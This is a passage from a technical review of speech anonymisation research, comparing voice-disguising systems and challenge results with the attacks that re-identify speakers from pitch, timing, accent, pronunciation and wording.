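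Codec language models also turn the voice into codes. A neural audio codec compresses each frame of sound into a few whole numbers, called tokens. In Panariello's system, which became a baseline in 2024, HuBERT and a further network convert the original speech into semantic tokens that represent the words. The system joins these to acoustic tokens from a recording of the pseudo-speaker. A language model then continues the sequence, much as a chatbot continues a text, generating acoustic tokens for the same words in the pseudo-speaker's voice. The codec converts these new tokens into sound.

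No acoustic tokens from the original speaker enter this process, so the original timbre can leak only through the semantic tokens. The first version made many word errors. Panariello brought the error rate down to nearly that of unprotected speech by also giving the vocoder information about the written characters.

### Borrowing frames from another speaker

Nearest-neighbour voice conversion doesn't try to separate the content from the voice. The software runs WavLM on the original utterance and on recordings of a target speaker. For each original frame, it finds the four closest target frames, n₁ to n₄, and replaces the original with their average:

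z′ = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄) / 4.

A vocoder turns the new sequence into sound. The words are preserved because WavLM places frames with the same speech sound close together. The vocoder receives only data from the target's recordings, but the search still depends on the original voice. WavLM vectors also encode the speaker, so the closest target frames are probably those that most resemble the original in pitch and timbre. The replacement also keeps the timing of every sound. This may explain why systems of this type typically had an EER of no more than 10% in the 2024 challenge.

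A Chinese team's system, GMM-Blender, also uses WavLM vectors but builds its target voice from four people. It sorts the vectors from 200 of their recordings into 2,000 clusters and blends four vectors from each cluster with random weights. The system's EER was 34.5%. Blending may account for some of the improvement, but the system differs from ordinary nearest-neighbour conversion in other ways.

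### Passing on only the text

Cascades discard the most sound because they keep only the text of what was said. A team from Johns Hopkins University used Whisper to transcribe each utterance and a synthesiser called VITS to read out the text. The only information about the speaker that can remain is in their choice of words and in any transcription errors their pronunciation causes.

Other cascades keep some of the expression. The challenge's own cascade turns speech into phonemes (symbols for individual sounds) instead of words, keeps each phoneme's original length, and multiplies its pitch and loudness by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4. This preserves the sentence's overall intonation, along with timing that may help identify the speaker.

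### One voice per speaker or per utterance

An operator must also decide how often to change the pseudo-speaker. In the 2020 and 2022 challenges, each speaker kept one new voice throughout. Since 2024, systems have had to treat every utterance independently, either by choosing a new voice each time or by giving everyone the same one.

If a helpline gives all of one person's calls the same artificial voice, anyone who hears them can link the calls without recognising the caller. The helpline also has to recognise the caller each time or store a record of who received which voice. Using a new voice for each call removes that link, so an attacker has to look for traces of the original speaker.

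In a recorded meeting, however, listeners could not follow who is talking if every sentence had a new voice or if everyone shared one voice. *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization* (2026) treats the two schemes as separate threat models, and EERs measured under one are weak evidence about the other.

Sometimes only one participant needs a new voice, such as the customer in a call with a company's employee. In *Target Speaker Anonymization in Multi-Speaker Recordings*, Tomashenko, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025) use a sample of the customer's voice to separate the customer's speech from the employee's, then anonymise it with Champion's system and mix the two back together. They tested this on artificial mixtures of two audiobook readers. With the better of two separation programs, the attacker's EER averaged 36.9%, but the word error rate for the whole conversation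 rose from 5.0% to 14.6%. Traces of the second voice remained in the separated speech and led the recogniser to insert extra words.

### The 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge

The 2024 challenge compared most of these methods under the same conditions. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems, which had to hide the speaker while preserving the words and the emotion. Tomashenko and colleagues published a full analysis in January 2026.

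The organisers tested privacy on LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, with 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. The semi-informed attacker retrained an ECAPA-TDNN recogniser on 104,014 disguised utterances from 921 people. The EER on undisguised speech was 4.6%.

For emotion, the organisers used IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between ten actors. A recogniser trained on the original recordings labelled each disguised utterance as angry, happy, sad or neutral. Its score is the unweighted average recall. This is the share of each emotion's utterances that it labels correctly, averaged over the four emotions, so guessing would score 25%.

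The table compares five of the submitted systems with the original speech.

| System | Method | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | None | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T8-1 | Cascade, text only | 49.5% | 3.8% | 30.6% |
| T30-2 | Cascade with added pitch and emotion | 46.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| T8-5 | Random mix of cascade and nearest-neighbour conversion | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
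| T10-2 | Codec with a replaced speaker vector | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T9 | GMM-Blender | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Of the 36 systems, 28 had an EER of at least 10%, 15 had at least 30%, and six had at least 40%. The Johns Hopkins cascade, T8-1, had an EER within half a percentage point of the ideal 50%.

Hiding the voice changed the words little but removed much of the emotion. Text preserves words well, but people express emotion largely through pitch, loudness and timing, which also help to identify them. The Johns Hopkins cascade discards all three, and the emotion recogniser labelled almost none of its sad utterances correctly. Team T30 tried to restore emotion by adding information about the original pitch, but its emotion score was slightly lower than that of the Johns Hopkins cascade. The recogniser was not trained on synthetic speech, so the scores may somewhat exaggerate the loss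 a human listener would notice.

GMM-Blender and T10-2 both include components designed to carry emotion over to the new voice, and their scores show that a system can disguise a voice considerably without flattening it. T10-2 belongs to a pair of systems that differ only in how they choose the new speaker vector s:

s = w · a + (1 − w) · r,

where a is the average of several real speakers' vectors, r is a random vector and w is the weight of the average. With w at 0.9, the EER was about 37% and the emotion score 65%. With w at 0.8, the EER rose to 40.4% and the emotion score fell to 60.8%.

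Average scores can hide differences between groups of speakers. Even on the original speech, the attacker's EER was 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. With one codec system, it was 34% for women and 20% for men, and with one voice conversion system, it was 24% for women and 37% for men.

### Mixing two methods

The Johns Hopkins team also combined its cascade with nearest-neighbour conversion. The software applies one of the two at random to each utterance, with odds set by the developers. Using the cascade more often improves privacy but preserves less emotion. The most private mixture, T8-5, had an EER of 41.3% and an emotion score of 47%.

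The EER of a mixture can be much higher than that of its weaker method because the attacker compares recordings in pairs. If each method handles half of the utterances, both recordings in a pair go through nearest-neighbour conversion only a quarter of the time. In all other pairs, at least one recording is synthesised from text and contains almost no trace of the original voice.

But a caller whose recording happens to go through nearest-neighbour conversion gets weaker protection. An attacker who can tell the two kinds of output apart could target those recordings, and the single EER for the mixture does not measure this risk.

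### Top systems that broke the rules

Two of the six systems with an EER of at least 40% did not comply with the challenge rules. One was T10-2, which had the best balance of privacy and preserved emotion. Its developers did not apply the same utterance-by-utterance randomisation to the attacker's training data as to the test data. The attacker was therefore trained on speech anonymised somewhat differently from the test speech, which may have raised the EER.

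Tomashenko and colleagues are inconsistent about which other system broke the rules. They name T12-5, a version of Champion's system with smoothed pitch, in their results section, but mark T25-1, which disguises a voice using a reference recording with a matching emotion, in their summary table. T25-1 seems likelier, because they also describe its violation. It detected emotion with a recogniser trained on IEMOCAP, the collection used for the emotion test. The violation probably made little difference, since the emotion score improved when the system's developers later substituted a permitted recogniser, and the other scores did not get significantly worse.

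Among the systems in the table that followed the rules and reached an EER of at least 40%, T8-5 has the best emotion score. Even the compliant systems' EERs apply only to the 2024 attacker, and stronger attackers have since lowered several of them considerably.

### A stronger attacker in 2026

The 2026 challenge opened in March, with results due by 30 June and a workshop planned alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. It has two tracks. The first repeats the English task of 2024, and the second requires a single system to disguise speech in French, Spanish, English and German. Both use a stronger attacker, which combines WavLM with ECAPA-TDNN. The organisers first trained it on about 9,000 hours of speech from several voice conversion systems so that it would learn what generally survives conversion. Each team then trains it further on speech disguised by its own system. The English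 track also adds pairs of a man and a woman, because an attacker may not know whether a disguise changes the speaker's apparent gender.

Miao and colleagues tested four baselines on the English track.

| Baseline | EER | Word error rate | Emotion recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| McAdams coefficient | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| Phoneme cascade | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
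| Codec language model | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| Vector quantisation | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

Vector quantisation still protects best, but its EER is well below the 34% measured in 2024. The attacker's extra training probably explains much of the drop. The new pairs may also contribute, since a man and a woman are easier to tell apart if anonymisation leaves some trace of gender. None of the baselines comes near the 40% EER required for the challenge's highest privacy category.

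In the multilingual track, a cascade that kept the original pitch, loudness and timing had an average EER of 11.8%. A version that estimated all three from the transcript had an average EER of 40.5%, so these features evidently carried much of the speaker's identity. It had an emotion score of 24.8%, no better than guessing, and a word error rate of 22.0%. Its EER was above 45% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English. The attacker's voice-converted training speech came from English audiobooks, so the higher EERs in the other languages may be due more to a weaker attacker than to better anonymisation.

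The same caution applies to *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026), which reports near-ideal EERs in seven languages for XTTSv2, an existing voice cloning system used without retraining.

### Disguising live speech

The systems in the 2024 challenge could analyse a whole utterance before producing any sound. A streaming system for telephone calls has to begin while the person is still talking, so it has little information about the rest of the sentence.

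*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a streaming codec language model. The system collects 320 milliseconds of speech, from which a speech recogniser computes content features, then waits another 120 milliseconds to align them with the codec's frames. The language model generates eight tokens for each 20-millisecond frame, from coarse to fine. If each token had to wait for the one before it, the last would arrive seven frames late. LiveAnon limits this delay to three frames, or 60 milliseconds, and generates the remaining tokens in parallel. The three delays add up to 500 milliseconds, not counting computing time. Collecting shorter pieces of speech reduces the total to 340 milliseconds.

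Kuzmin, Lee and Chng (2026) focus on emotion in *StreamVoiceAnon+*. They adapted Stream-Voice-Anon, a program that researchers have also used to protect users of spoken dialogue models. The original program often produced happy-sounding speech whatever the speaker's mood, so they retrained it on pairs of recordings by the same actor. In each pair, the voice sample was neutral and the speech to reproduce was often emotional, so the model could get the emotion only from the speech it was reproducing. Emotion recall rose from 39.7% to 49.2%, and recall for sad speech rose from 8.0% to 42.6%.

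The table uses the 2024 challenge's tests and attackers. The lazy-informed attacker disguises its reference recordings but does not retrain its recogniser.

| System | Built-in delay | Word error rate | Emotion recall | EER, lazy-informed | EER, semi-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 80 ms | 5.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 14.6% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon | 180 ms | 4.5% | 39.7% | 47.2% | 15.9% |
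| StreamVoiceAnon+ | 180 ms | 5.8% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 18.3% |
| DarkStream | 200 ms | 8.8% | 34.7% | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| LiveAnon | 500 ms | 4.3% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 32.3% |

All five systems look almost perfect against the weaker attacker. Kuzmin and colleagues cite the 49.0% EER as evidence of strong privacy, but it falls to 18.3% once the attacker retrains. LiveAnon resists identification best but has the longest delay, and its EER is only 18.0% against the 2026 attacker. Kim and colleagues gave every utterance the same target voice and left open how well the system would prevent linking if the voices varied.

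The time limit on live systems worsens their results, as a comparison with offline systems shows. Kuzmin and colleagues cite an offline system, EASY, with an EER of 45.9% against the 2024 semi-informed attacker and an emotion recall of 63.8%. A live cascade such as the one by Kacprzak and colleagues can also come close to an EER of 50%, but it adds about 0.7 seconds of delay and reads everything in a synthetic voice.

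### Choosing a method for a diagnosis

Doctors and researchers who use speech to detect illness need more than the words and the emotion. Cui and colleagues, who also tested redaction on hotline calls, compared five anonymisation methods on 14 diagnostic tasks in five languages. For each task, they trained software to recognise the illness and measured how much anonymising the voices reduced its accuracy.

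Three of the methods use simple signal processing. The first shifts men's pitch up and women's down by three semitones, which raises an average man's pitch from 120 to about 143 hertz and lowers an average woman's from 210 to about 177. The second stretches the frequency spectrum by 10%, and the third uses the McAdams coefficient. The other two methods are neural voice conversion and a cascade.

| Diagnostic task | Effect of the methods | Probable reason |
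|---|---|---|
| Voice disorders, such as laryngitis, vocal fold paralysis and cleft palate | Voice conversion and the cascade did serious damage; changing the resonances generally did less | The signs of illness are in the fine detail of the sound |
| Depression or Alzheimer's disease, from reading a set text aloud | The cascade did significant damage | Everyone reads the same words, so the signs are in the rhythm and voice |
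| Most other mental health and cognitive tasks | Several methods preserved accuracy | The signs are also in the choice of words, pauses and broad intonation |

The cascade reduced detection of voice disorders almost to chance, because its synthesiser reproduces a hoarse patient's words in a healthy voice, removing the symptom along with the identity. Stretching the spectrum preserved words and emotion best of the three signal-processing methods but had the lowest EER of all five methods.

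Cui and colleagues built an agent called CASA, in which a language model picks a method, checks the results and tries again if they are not good enough. CASA met their criteria on all 14 tasks, compared with eight for the best single method. The comparison favours CASA because it could try several methods and settings on each task. Two of the tasks also required redacting the spoken words, which none of the five methods does.

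The criteria allowed diagnostic accuracy to fall by less than three percentage points and required an EER of only 20%, which is far from anonymity. A semi-informed attacker had an average EER of 33.8% on CASA's output.

The researchers used CASA to share one collection of recordings, from 1,223 people assessed for suicide risk, with a laboratory in Shanghai. Clinicians rated the disguised recordings 4.78 out of 5 for preserving relevant meaning but 3.56 for relevant sound qualities.

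### A voice-masked release

Outside researchers can request the JapanEEG collection with the voices already disguised. Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production*, recorded three men for 1,020 hours while measuring their brain and facial muscle activity. The men had agreed to long-term sharing on condition that the data would not identify them.

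The researchers used Seed-VC, a voice conversion program that extracts the content of speech with Whisper's encoder and regenerates it in the voice of a reference recording. They used another program to generate the reference voice from a written description, so the converted speech doesn't imitate a real person. They silenced everything outside the participants' speech, including the experimenter's voice, and withheld the original recordings.

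To test the masking, Sato and colleagues gave an attacker separate recordings of the three men and of 50 other Japanese speakers. The EER was 14% for the original speech and 52% after masking. The attacker masked its reference recordings in the same way, but they do not describe retraining the recogniser on masked speech. Their attacker therefore resembles the lazy-informed one, against which the streaming systems also looked almost perfect. The 52% figure is also imprecise because there were only three participants.

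The effect on the words varied by speaker. The character error rate in automatic transcripts barely changed for two of the men (from 7.5% to 8.2% and from 4.7% to 4.8%), but it rose from 26.6% to 42.6% for the third, who spoke fast.

All three speak in the same invented voice, but the files are labelled with the participant who is talking. An attacker can therefore combine between 40 and 307 hours of speech per man without having to work out which recordings belong together. The masked speech also keeps the original timing, typically to within 2 milliseconds, because researchers need to match it to the brain signals. Anyone who wants the data must sign an agreement not to identify the participants, which provides some protection if the masking fails.

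## Pitch, rhythm and accent after the voice is replaced

Most anonymisation systems replace the speaker embedding but take the pitch and content streams from the original recording. The sequence of content frames also determines the timing. Several researchers have tested how much these streams reveal about the speaker by giving an attacker one kind of information at a time.

### The shape of the pitch contour

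Champion trained a speaker recogniser on pitch contours alone (the fundamental frequency of each frame, in order). Its EER on LibriSpeech audiobooks was 19.6%, compared with 4.3% for a recogniser that used ordinary acoustic features.

The usual treatment moves the contour into the target speaker's range. If f(t) is the logarithm of the pitch at frame t, the software computes

f′(t) = m_new + (s_new / s_old) · (f(t) − m_old),

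where m is a speaker's mean and s the standard deviation. Take a contour of 2, 4, 6 and 4 semitones above some reference note. For a target with a mean of 12 and twice the spread, it becomes 8, 12, 16 and 12. The average and range now belong to the target, but the peak still comes third and the line rises and falls in the same proportions.

Champion tested this scaling, rounding to a small number of pitch levels, and random noise, retraining the recogniser each time.

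| Change to the contour | EER from pitch alone |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Scaling | 19.9% |
| Rounding | 19.2% |
| Weaker noise | 30.9% |
| Stronger noise | 36.0% |
| Scaling and rounding | 26.7% |
| Scaling and weaker noise | 44.2% |
| Scaling and stronger noise | 46.0% |

Scaling alone made no difference, so the contour's shape must be enough to recognise people about as well as before. Combining scaling with noise probably works because noise blurs the shape and scaling removes the average, which noise leaves in place. The last two figures are uncertain by seven to nine points.

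Smoothing the pitch contour doesn't help either. Gaznepoglu and Peters (2021), in *Exploring the Importance of F0 Trajectories for Speaker Anonymization using X-vectors*, tested eight changes to the contour in a system that swaps x-vectors. The EER was 33.6% with the original contour and 33.8% with a smoothed one. Replacing the whole contour with the recording's average pitch lowered the EER to 30.2%, because every recording of a person then had the same monotone and was easier to link to the others. Adding a random drift up and down raised it to 36.3% but made some of the intonation unnatural. The attacker in these tests did not retrain on disguised speech, so the figures probably overstate how well all the methods hide the speaker. Gaznepoglu and Peters also point out that scaling is reversible, since an attacker with an undisguised recording of a suspect can scale the disguised contour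 back to the suspect's range and compare the two.

Champion's thesis includes a warning about such tests. In one experiment, scaling appeared to raise the EER of a complete system from 8.3% to 16.5%. But when everyone received the same new voice, which let the attacker produce training data that matched the disguise exactly, the EER was 11.2% without scaling and 11.6% with it. Champion therefore withdrew an earlier published claim that scaling improves privacy. Adding noise to the pitch also made no difference to the complete system, apparently because the attacker could learn more from the content features.

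Another option is to discard the original pitch contour. Gaznepoglu and Peters (2023), in *Deep Learning-based F0 Synthesis for Speaker Anonymization*, trained a network to generate a new contour from the other features, which improved both the EER and the word error rate. The new contour can still reflect the speaker if those features contain information about the speaker.

Most recent systems at least hide a person's pitch range. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each frequency occurred in recordings of 40 people, before and after seven systems from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge disguised the voices. After the disguise, the counts could no longer identify most of the speakers. But the counts ignore the order of the frames, so they cannot show whether the shape of the pitch contour survived.

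### How long each sound lasts

People differ in how fast they talk and in which sounds they stretch. At the same overall tempo, one speaker may lengthen vowels and shorten consonants while another does the reverse. Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024) report in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification* that all six baseline systems of the 2024 challenge left the speaking rate and the length of every sound unchanged.

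They tested how well these lengths identify a person without any neural speaker recogniser. Software aligned each recording with its transcript to find where every phoneme began and ended, and then averaged the length of each phoneme for each speaker. The distance between speakers i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − (1/N) Σ min(μᵢ(k)/μⱼ(k), μⱼ(k)/μᵢ(k)), summed over the N phonemes k,

where μᵢ(k) is the average length of phoneme k for speaker i. Suppose there are two phonemes. One speaker's last 100 and 60 milliseconds on average, and another's 80 and 75. Both ratios are 0.8, so the distance is 0.2.

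On undisguised audiobooks by 2,338 readers, the equal error rate (EER) was about 39% with one utterance per comparison and 2.5% with 60. Speaking rate alone gave an EER of 11.8% with 60 utterances. After every utterance was stretched or compressed to the same average rate, the EER was still only 2.0% with a finer set of 336 sound categories. The pattern of long and short sounds therefore identifies a reader even when tempo is the same, and changing the speed of a recording does not remove that pattern.

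They repeated the test on speech from 921 readers that had gone through two anonymisation systems: the challenge's phoneme cascade, which keeps the original lengths, and the Johns Hopkins cascade, which passes on only text.

| Utterances per comparison | Original speech | Phoneme cascade | Text-only cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2% | 40.2% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 21.3% | 41.8% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 13.9% | 36.2% |
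| 60 | 2.5% | 7.0% | 26.3% |

These are the best results from several settings of the method. For the attack to work, the attacker must already know that a group of recordings comes from one person. A publisher reveals this by labelling files by participant, as in the masked Japanese recordings.

The 26.3% in the last column is odd because a synthesiser generated all the lengths. Tomashenko and colleagues suggest that the book affects how a passage is read. LibriSpeech's distinctive texts may have helped the attacker in the other columns too.

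A learned model extracts more from the same information. In Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, an ECAPA-TDNN recogniser received the sequence of phonemes and their lengths instead of sound. With eight utterances on each side, its EER was 1.8% on original speech and 3.9% on speech from the phoneme cascade. A conventional recogniser retrained on the cascade's output reached 2.0%, but it works against only that system. The timing recogniser was trained on original speech and needed no retraining, so an attacker could use it against any system that preserves timing. However, it used exact transcripts, and an attacker relying on speech recognition would do somewhat worse.

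Conversation may reveal less about a speaker's identity than reading aloud. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* reports tests in which a speaker recogniser received phoneme sequences with and without the phonemes' lengths. Adding the lengths lowered the equal error rate from 30.4% to 23.7% on undisguised audiobooks, and from 42.1% to 39.0% on spontaneous conversations between people with varied accents. The recogniser had trained only on audiobooks, so it may not have learned habits that appear in conversation.

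*Private kNN-VC* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) can replace the speaker's timing. It adds a network to nearest-neighbour voice conversion that predicts a new length for each sound from the phoneme sequence. If a sound lasts five frames and the prediction is three, the software drops the second and fourth. Using only predicted lengths raised the EER from 10.4% to 22.5%, so the attacker had been exploiting the timing, but the remaining leakage had to come from something else.

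### How much an accent helps

An accent affects the choice of vowels, melody and rhythm at once, so it is hard to measure separately. Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation*, used GenAID, an accent classifier whose training penalises it for encoding who is speaking. GenAID should produce similar vectors for two people from Glasgow and different vectors for one person from Glasgow and one from Manila.

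The first test measured whether accents survive anonymisation, using 1,300 utterances from 130 speakers with 13 English accents. GenAID identified the correct accent in 57% of the original utterances. Its accuracy fell to 28% after anonymisation with the challenge's codec language model, 10% with the phoneme cascade, and 7.7% with vector quantisation, which is no better than guessing.

They then used GenAID's vectors to match speakers in LibriSpeech and compared the results with those of two other recognisers. One was an ECAPA-TDNN model that relies mostly on timbre. The other, which they call non-timbral, was a WavLM model trained on speech with converted voices, so it had to learn from rhythm, intonation, accent and style. The table gives the EERs for a lazy-informed attacker.

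| System | Timbre | Non-timbral cues | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme cascade | 45.7% | 34.7% | 44.1% |
| Codec language model | 49.5% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Vector quantisation | 48.7% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| T8-5 (cascade mixed with nearest-neighbour conversion) | 48.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| T10-2 (codec with a replaced speaker vector) | 35.9% | 22.1% | 38.6% |

Accent alone gives the attacker a modest advantage, with an error rate typically a few points below chance. Bakari and colleagues conclude that accent is the dominant remaining cue in some systems, but the non-timbral recogniser did clearly better than accent alone against every one of them, so rhythm, intonation and style must also contribute a good deal. Accent-based attacks might work better on a collection with more varied accents. None of these recognisers had been retrained on disguised speech. When Chandra and colleagues tested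 retrained versions, the non-timbral recogniser still identified speakers more often than ECAPA-TDNN for six of the seven systems.

An accent can reveal more than these averages suggest if few people in the group share it. Anyone who can still hear the accent can identify the only Scottish caller to a small helpline. Bakari and colleagues found that protection varied by accent. After the codec language model replaced the voice, GenAID still recognised the accent in 62% of the utterances with an English accent and 41% of the Scottish ones, but only 2% of the Malaysian ones.

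The high scores for North American accents need careful interpretation. GenAID labelled 67% of Canadian utterances correctly after the phoneme cascade, but the cascade tends to make every speaker sound North American. GenAID could therefore label many Canadians correctly even if the cascade had removed their original accents.

Bakari and colleagues also tested a version of the codec language model whose vocoder receives the written characters of each word, which pushes pronunciation towards the standard. Accent recognition fell from 28% to 18%. On LibriSpeech, the non-timbral recogniser's EER rose from 32.0% to 38.6%, while GenAID's barely changed. The new version also has a different vocoder, so the improvement may not be due to the characters alone.

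### Pronunciation detail in the content features

A phoneme label records only that someone said "s", but the content features in most voice conversion systems record much more. They are taken from the hundreds of numbers that a speech recogniser computes for every frame before it assigns a label. Those numbers can reflect a slight whistle in the "s" or a vowel made a little further back in the mouth. The synthesiser uses this detail to produce natural speech, so it may reproduce the original speaker's pronunciation in the new voice.

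Content features identify speakers almost as well as ordinary acoustic features do. When Champion trained a speaker recogniser on 256 content features per frame, its equal error rate was 6.7%, compared with 3.7% for acoustic features. This explains why changing the pitch had no effect on the complete system.

Adversarial training is one attempt to remove this information. A second network is trained to identify the speaker from the content features, and the speech recogniser is trained to make it fail. But the second network learns to identify only the speakers in its training data. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the protection did not extend to new speakers, even against an attacker with the same design as the second network.

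Franzreb and colleagues limited how many ways the software can pronounce each sound. Their program sorts the target speaker's WavLM frames by phoneme, groups each phoneme's frames into 32, 16 or 8 clusters, and uses only the cluster averages. With eight clusters per phoneme and the original timing, the EER was 49.6%, which looks like complete anonymity.

The higher EER was largely an artefact of how the target voices were chosen. The program converted women's speech to women's voices and men's speech to men's, and the attacker performed poorly with two separate sets of targets. When the program chose from all the targets at random, the same method's EER fell to 18.3%. The disguised speech must have contained enough information to identify many speakers in both tests, although the attacker found it only in the second.

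### Differential privacy: a limit on what any attacker can learn

A test with one attacker cannot rule out a better one. Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for doing so, which computer scientists developed for publishing figures about groups without exposing individuals. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

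P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the output can depend on the input. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about the input. At ε = 1, the probability of any output differs between two inputs by a factor of at most 2.72. An attacker who thought two recordings equally likely to be the source could become at most 73% sure that it was one of them. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the attacker could be practically certain.

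Programs usually meet this definition by adding random noise in proportion to Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the numbers can differ between two inputs. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that noise added directly to the pitch or the content features destroyed what they wanted to preserve, so they put it inside the networks that produce them:

- For pitch, one network encodes the contour as numbers between 0 and 1, the software adds noise to these, and a second network rebuilds a contour. Training rewards a high correlation with the original, which favours the broad rise and fall over small local movements.
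- For content, the software scales each frame's 256 features so that their absolute values sum to 1 and adds noise there. The rest of the speech recogniser then learns to recognise the words despite the noise.

The new speaker embedding does not depend on the recording, so it needs no noise. The researchers tested each stream by having a classifier pick the speaker from 921 people. At ε = 1, its accuracy fell from 97% to 14% on content features and from about 37% to 5% on pitch. They also tested complete systems against a semi-informed attacker.

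| ε | Speaker identified from content features | EER, complete system | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 40% | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 14% | 30.0% | 7.8% |

The noise roughly doubled the EER and slightly reduced the accuracy of the words. But the guarantee is far weaker than "ε = 1" suggests. For pitch, ε covers the whole utterance, while for content it covers a single frame, and the values add up. An utterance in one part of LibriSpeech has 743 frames on average, so the total is 1 + 743 = 744. The permitted factor is then e^744, a number with more than 300 digits, so the proof excludes practically no attack. The improvement in the table is real, but it was measured against one attacker, like the results of systems without any proof. More refined ways of adding up ε give smaller totals, but further utterances by the same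 person increase them again.

The guarantee also does not cover timing. The system keeps the same number of frames and puts the stretches without pitch back in their original places, so the attacks that identify speakers by phoneme length should still work. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that speaking rate may reveal something about the speaker.

A more basic problem is that the definition applies to any two utterances, even two with different words. If ε were small for a whole utterance, a listener could hardly tell what the speaker had said. Shamsabadi and colleagues therefore call for a weaker definition that protects only the speaker's identity.

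*DP-VOXLET* (2026) adopts such a definition, which compares two speakers whose content features are identical. The software adds noise only to the speaker embedding and leaves the content untouched. A parameter μ takes the place of ε, and smaller values again mean more privacy. The definition implies that no attacker can have an EER below

Φ(−μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table compares this floor, calculated from the formula, with the EERs that the paper reports.

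| μ | Floor from the formula | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 41.2% |

At the three most private settings, the attacker did better than the floor allows. Each figure comes from a single run, but all three deviate in the same direction, so an assumption behind the proof has probably failed. It is most likely the assumption that the content features contain no information about the speaker. The paper concedes that this is impossible to prove, but describes the leakage as minimal. The distinctive texts of the audiobooks may also have helped the attacker.

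The noise may also be too weak. The software limits each embedding's length to U and treats U as the greatest possible distance between two embeddings, but two vectors of length U pointing in opposite directions are 2U apart. Correcting this would lower the floors for the last two rows to 42% and 46%, still above the measured values.

*Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning* (2025) instead adds noise to the part of a speech codec that represents the words, because adversarial training does not guarantee privacy for speakers outside the training data. The noise addresses the stream that *DP-VOXLET* leaves alone, but brings back the problem of protecting the speaker without losing the words.

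### Keeping the expression and losing the habit

Pitch, timing and pronunciation also convey how a speaker feels. Experiments by Franzreb and colleagues show what is lost when these are removed one after another. The first row is ordinary nearest-neighbour conversion with targets of the speaker's own gender, and the other rows use random targets.

| Versions of each phoneme | Timing | EER | Emotion recall | Word error rate |
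|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Original | 10.4% | 50% | 2.9% |
| 32 | Original | 17.8% | 42% | 3.7% |
| 8 | Original | 18.3% | 39% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 70% predicted | 26.6% | 37% | 5.7% |
| 8 | Fully predicted | 29.4% | 35% | 7.3% |

Each step makes both the speaker harder to identify and the emotion harder to recognise (chance is 25%). The network that predicts the timing was trained on recordings of one woman reading aloud, without information about the speaker's mood, so a better predictor might preserve more of the emotion.

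Even then, preserving emotion would conflict to some extent with hiding the speaker's identity. Listeners hear sadness partly as a departure from a person's usual way of talking, so ideal software would remove what is usual and keep the departure. Learning what is usual requires many recordings known to be from the same person. A system that processes each utterance separately cannot distinguish a sad speaker from one who always talks slowly and in a low pitch. If it keeps the slowness, an attacker with 60 sentences from a habitually slow speaker can average them and recover the habit.

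## Identifying speakers by their words

A transcript drops pitch, timbre and most of the timing but keeps the speaker's words. A cascade, which synthesizes new speech from the transcript, keeps them as well. Researchers have long used wording to identify who wrote anonymous texts, and the same methods work on transcribed speech, though their accuracy depends on how much of that speech the attacker has.

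### What remains after the names are gone

Suppose a caller tells a helpline, "Um, so I says to Maria, I says, you can't be going up to that clinic in Leeds every blessed Tuesday, you know what I mean?" Redaction software masks "Maria" and "Leeds" and leaves the other 24 words. They include a filler ("um"), a regional verb form used twice ("I says"), a favourite adjective ("blessed") and a closing tag ("you know what I mean"). The caller may also have a habit of quoting conversations instead of summarising them. The topic, weekly visits to a clinic, could come up in other calls.

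None of these details identifies the caller on its own, because thousands of people say "um" and "you know what I mean", so an attacker has to compare how often each habit occurs over many sentences. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Doddington, who found in 2001 that frequent two-word phrases distinguished telephone speakers surprisingly well.

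Current attacks use authorship models, which represent a person's wording the way speaker embeddings represent a voice. One such model, LUAR, was trained on Reddit comments by a million people. It turns a collection of someone's sentences into a single vector, and the attacker compares two transcripts by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

### Recognising the book instead of the reader

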